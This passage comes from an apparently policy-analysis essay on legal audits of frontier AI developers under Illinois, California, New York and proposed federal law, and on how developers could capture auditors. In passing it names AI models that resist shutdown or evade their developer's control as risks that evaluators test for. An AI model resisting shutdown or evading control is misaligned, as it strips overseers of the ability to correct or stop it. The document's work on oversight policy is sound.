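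The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve help with weapons of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. A model that resists shutdown could fall into the last group if the possible harm were large enough.

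The auditor has to report whether the developer has substantially complied with these rules, which include following its own framework. The developer therefore writes much of the standard the auditor applies. Suppose one company promises in its framework to run 200 shutdown scenarios and delay releasing any model that resists in more than 5% of them. An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests and obeyed its rule. Another company might promise only to "consider shutdown behaviour as part of a holistic assessment". The second company would find it easier to pass its audit, but readers would learn very little about its model from the result.

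The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the results. Neither may have a "financial interest" in the other, but the Act's definitions don't explain this term. The term clearly covers an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it is less clear whether it covers an evaluator that receives free computing, or a consultancy that also has a commercial partnership with the developer, as Accenture has with Anthropic. The audit provisions don't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor.

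The Act gives auditors more access than most private agreements do. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. These are sensible precautions against leaks, but an auditor without notes or copies would struggle to document its evidence. The audit provisions do not name anyone to settle disputes over what is "reasonably necessary".

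Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe each type of redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. Readers would then know that something was missing, which they could not always tell from METR's Frontier Risk Report. But the state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version. And since the developer can impose confidentiality on the auditor, the auditor may be unable to say publicly that a redaction was unjustified. METR has negotiated the right to do so at Anthropic, so in this respect a private agreement gives an evaluator more freedom than the law does.

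The report must also name the people who did the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and include the lead auditor's signature. An auditor who signs a misleading report has more to lose than an unnamed employee of a firm.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a developer with annual turnover of $20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million.

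### California and New York

California has taken the opposite approach by regulating auditors without requiring developers to hire one. SB 813, which the state approved on September 9, 2026, creates a status for independent verification organisations (IVOs), expert bodies that an authority has recognised as qualified to assess AI systems. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 2028 to write criteria for choosing IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. It must reach its conclusions free from the company's control and report each year any changes in its funding that could affect its independence.

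The law explicitly does not require any developer to use an IVO. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A developer may still want an audit because, if someone sues over harm from a model, an audit to a recognised standard counts as relevant evidence, though it does not decide the case. Connecticut has a pilot scheme with up to five IVOs, and verified companies there can also use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. These rules give developers a reason to pay for an audit, but mainly for a favourable one.

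A companion law, AB 1405, sets up a register of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. METR's usual tests of what a model can do would probably not count as such audits. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors cannot audit their own work or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. Their reports must identify material gaps in the evidence or access they had. But the reports go to the audited company, and the reporting rules do not require it to publish them.

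Earlier versions of the bill also banned auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law forbids individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they work on the audit. An auditor who hopes to join Anthropic can therefore apply the day after finishing its audit. The stricter rule might have discouraged some specialists from becoming auditors, but it would have removed a strong reason to impress the client.

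New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its final, amended version is structured much like California's 2025 transparency law. Both laws generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Illinois copied most of this model and, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), added the compulsory audit.

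Disclosure rules don't give outside evaluators a right to access, but they can reveal when a developer used none. The Illinois rule, for instance, requires a large developer to state with each new model how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none could comply by saying so, though customers might then ask why.

### Proposals in Congress

The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large developers to be assessed every six months by an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. CAISI would develop methods and standards. In October, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* still listed the bill as introduced, not enacted.

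A separate discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also proposes audits twice a year by IVOs that CAISI would license. It would override some state laws on AI and protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. That protection might encourage more organisations to become evaluators, since few could afford to be sued over a disaster, but it would also reduce an evaluator's legal risk from writing a careless report.

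Under either proposal, the Commerce Department or its institute would decide who may evaluate. The White House has already told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, and a future administration could use licences to reward friendly evaluators or exclude critical ones.

Under a draft bill circulated by Anthropic, the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Key Institutional Considerations*. A risk would count only if a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control of a model could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A finding that a model resists 10% of shutdown orders would probably not meet that test unless the evaluator could also show how the resistance would lead to harm on that scale. A high threshold protects developers from political interference, but it would also leave many serious findings without legal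 effect.

If Congress passed a law, developers might not need a second audit for Illinois. The Illinois Act allows the state to accept compliance with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that requires equivalent audits and incident reports. A developer that chose this route and then broke the federal rules would also violate the Illinois Act. This option partly addresses the industry's concern about having to follow different laws in different states. The White House Accord would probably not qualify, because it doesn't legally require anything.

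### How developers could capture an IVO

Regulators and auditors are "captured" when they come to serve the interests of the people they are supposed to check. *Key Institutional Considerations* argues that IVOs could be captured through their staff and the questions they study, as well as through money.

An official licence does not remove the problem with money. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid government-designated agencies to rate packages of debt. If one agency refused to give a package the top rating, the bank could take it to another. An AI developer could do the same if it were free to choose among licensed IVOs. Suppose that each IVO has a 70% chance of treating a certain fault as serious, independently of the others. A developer that has to accept one particular IVO has a 30% chance of avoiding a bad report. If it can sound out three and hire the most lenient, its chance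 rises to

1 − 0.7³,

or about 66%. None of the three has to be dishonest for this to work, since the developer only needs them to differ in their judgement.

Capture through staff is harder to see. The pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' staff. The two groups often know each other socially and think alike about AI, so they might overlook the same risks. *Key Institutional Considerations* suggests borrowing a method from forensic laboratories, which slip simulated cases into an analyst's ordinary work to test the analyst's accuracy. An overseer could, for example, add a transcript with a known shutdown failure to the hundreds an evaluator is reading. This would catch carelessness and lack of skill, but it would be less useful against sympathy for a particular company, because an evaluator might spot the failure and then describe it too kindly.

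Developers can also influence which questions evaluators ask. *Key Institutional Considerations* criticizes existing laws for concentrating on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models and neglecting more common harms that occur when businesses and public services use AI. Two of its four writers run a project to measure how AI performs in real use, so they have an interest in this broader approach. Its description of catastrophic risk as the developers' agenda is only partly convincing, since many of the developers' harshest critics have the same priority. But developers do help write the rules. California's SB 813 requires the state to include engineers from competing AI companies in the working groups that help develop criteria for IVOs. These engineers know the technology, and competitors may expose each other's excuses, but all of them would benefit from rules that are easy to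 satisfy.

*Key Institutional Considerations* proposes dividing the work to make capture harder. Lawmakers and standards bodies would write the rules, IVOs would apply them, and another body would license and inspect the IVOs. Regulators and courts would decide what to do about the findings. With the compulsory fund also in place, a developer would have to influence several organisations instead of one. The plan would require a large new bureaucracy, much of which would need to recruit from the same small group of experts.

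### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the Accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of the company's board. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. He said he would name someone to oversee it.

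*Key Institutional Considerations* treats the Accord as an endorsement of self-regulation, in which companies choose and pay their own evaluators. A promise to have an external auditor also leaves open how much the auditor will do, whether anyone outside the company will read the report, and what happens if the company ignores it. A company could keep the promise by letting a specialist search its training runs for signs that a model resists control, or by hiring an accounting firm to confirm that the right managers had signed the right forms.

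The Accord may still have some practical effect. It includes Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code, and xAI, which said in 2025 that it had commissioned no outside tests before release. OpenAI has presented its November agreements with four outside assessors as part of its commitments under the Accord. Voluntary terms are also quicker to agree on. Trump's June order on testing models before release was voluntary too, and EY notes that the administration had shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and the industry raised concerns about innovation. But a company that joined the Accord under political pressure could drop its auditor once the pressure eased.

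### Would a legal duty end the dependence?

A legal duty removes the threat that a developer will refuse access to every outside evaluator. If Anthropic stopped inviting METR today, outsiders could lose their best view of the company's internal risks. Under the Illinois law, Anthropic would have to hire a competent auditor every year and show it the necessary records, even if it disliked the last report.

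But Anthropic need not hire the same auditor again. It could replace a strict firm with a more lenient one and still comply, so the first firm has much the same reason to please its client as before. A yearly duty may even give the auditor more to lose. An auditor that expects to keep a $1 million contract for five years has $5 million at risk, far more than an evaluator invited for a single test.

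The law already required Gujarat's factories to have audits, but false reports were common until researchers changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked. Illinois lets AI developers choose and pay their auditors, and its audit provisions do not require anyone to repeat the auditor's work.

A right to information can also fail in practice. *Key Institutional Considerations* cites Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside company, FAST Enterprises, for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for the data, the agency did not provide complete and timely records, which impeded later audits. An AI auditor would face a company with better lawyers than a state agency has and real trade secrets to protect.

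A company also doesn't have to wait for the Illinois audit before it releases a model. Leading developers release a new model about every two months on average, so one annual audit would cover about six releases. If the auditor found in December that a model released in February had never gone through its shutdown tests, people would have been using it for ten months. Six-monthly assessments under the FRONTIER AI Act would shorten the delay, but each would still cover about three releases. METR and SecureBio would still need a developer's invitation to test a model before its release.

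Developers might also use the legal audit as a reason to do less voluntarily. A company that had met Illinois's audit requirement could tell METR that it didn't need more outside evaluators. That would weaken oversight if the legal auditor only checked compliance with a vague framework, while METR had been searching for misbehaviour. But some developers now give almost no outside evaluators access, and for them even a narrow audit would be an improvement.

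Illinois could fix the main flaw without setting up a large fund. It could keep the yearly audit but follow Brundage's suggestion that developers pay for auditors without choosing them. Illinois would pick each auditor, perhaps from California's list of IVOs, and set the fee. It would have to watch who got on the list, and auditors would still need a quick way to get a ruling when a developer withheld its records.
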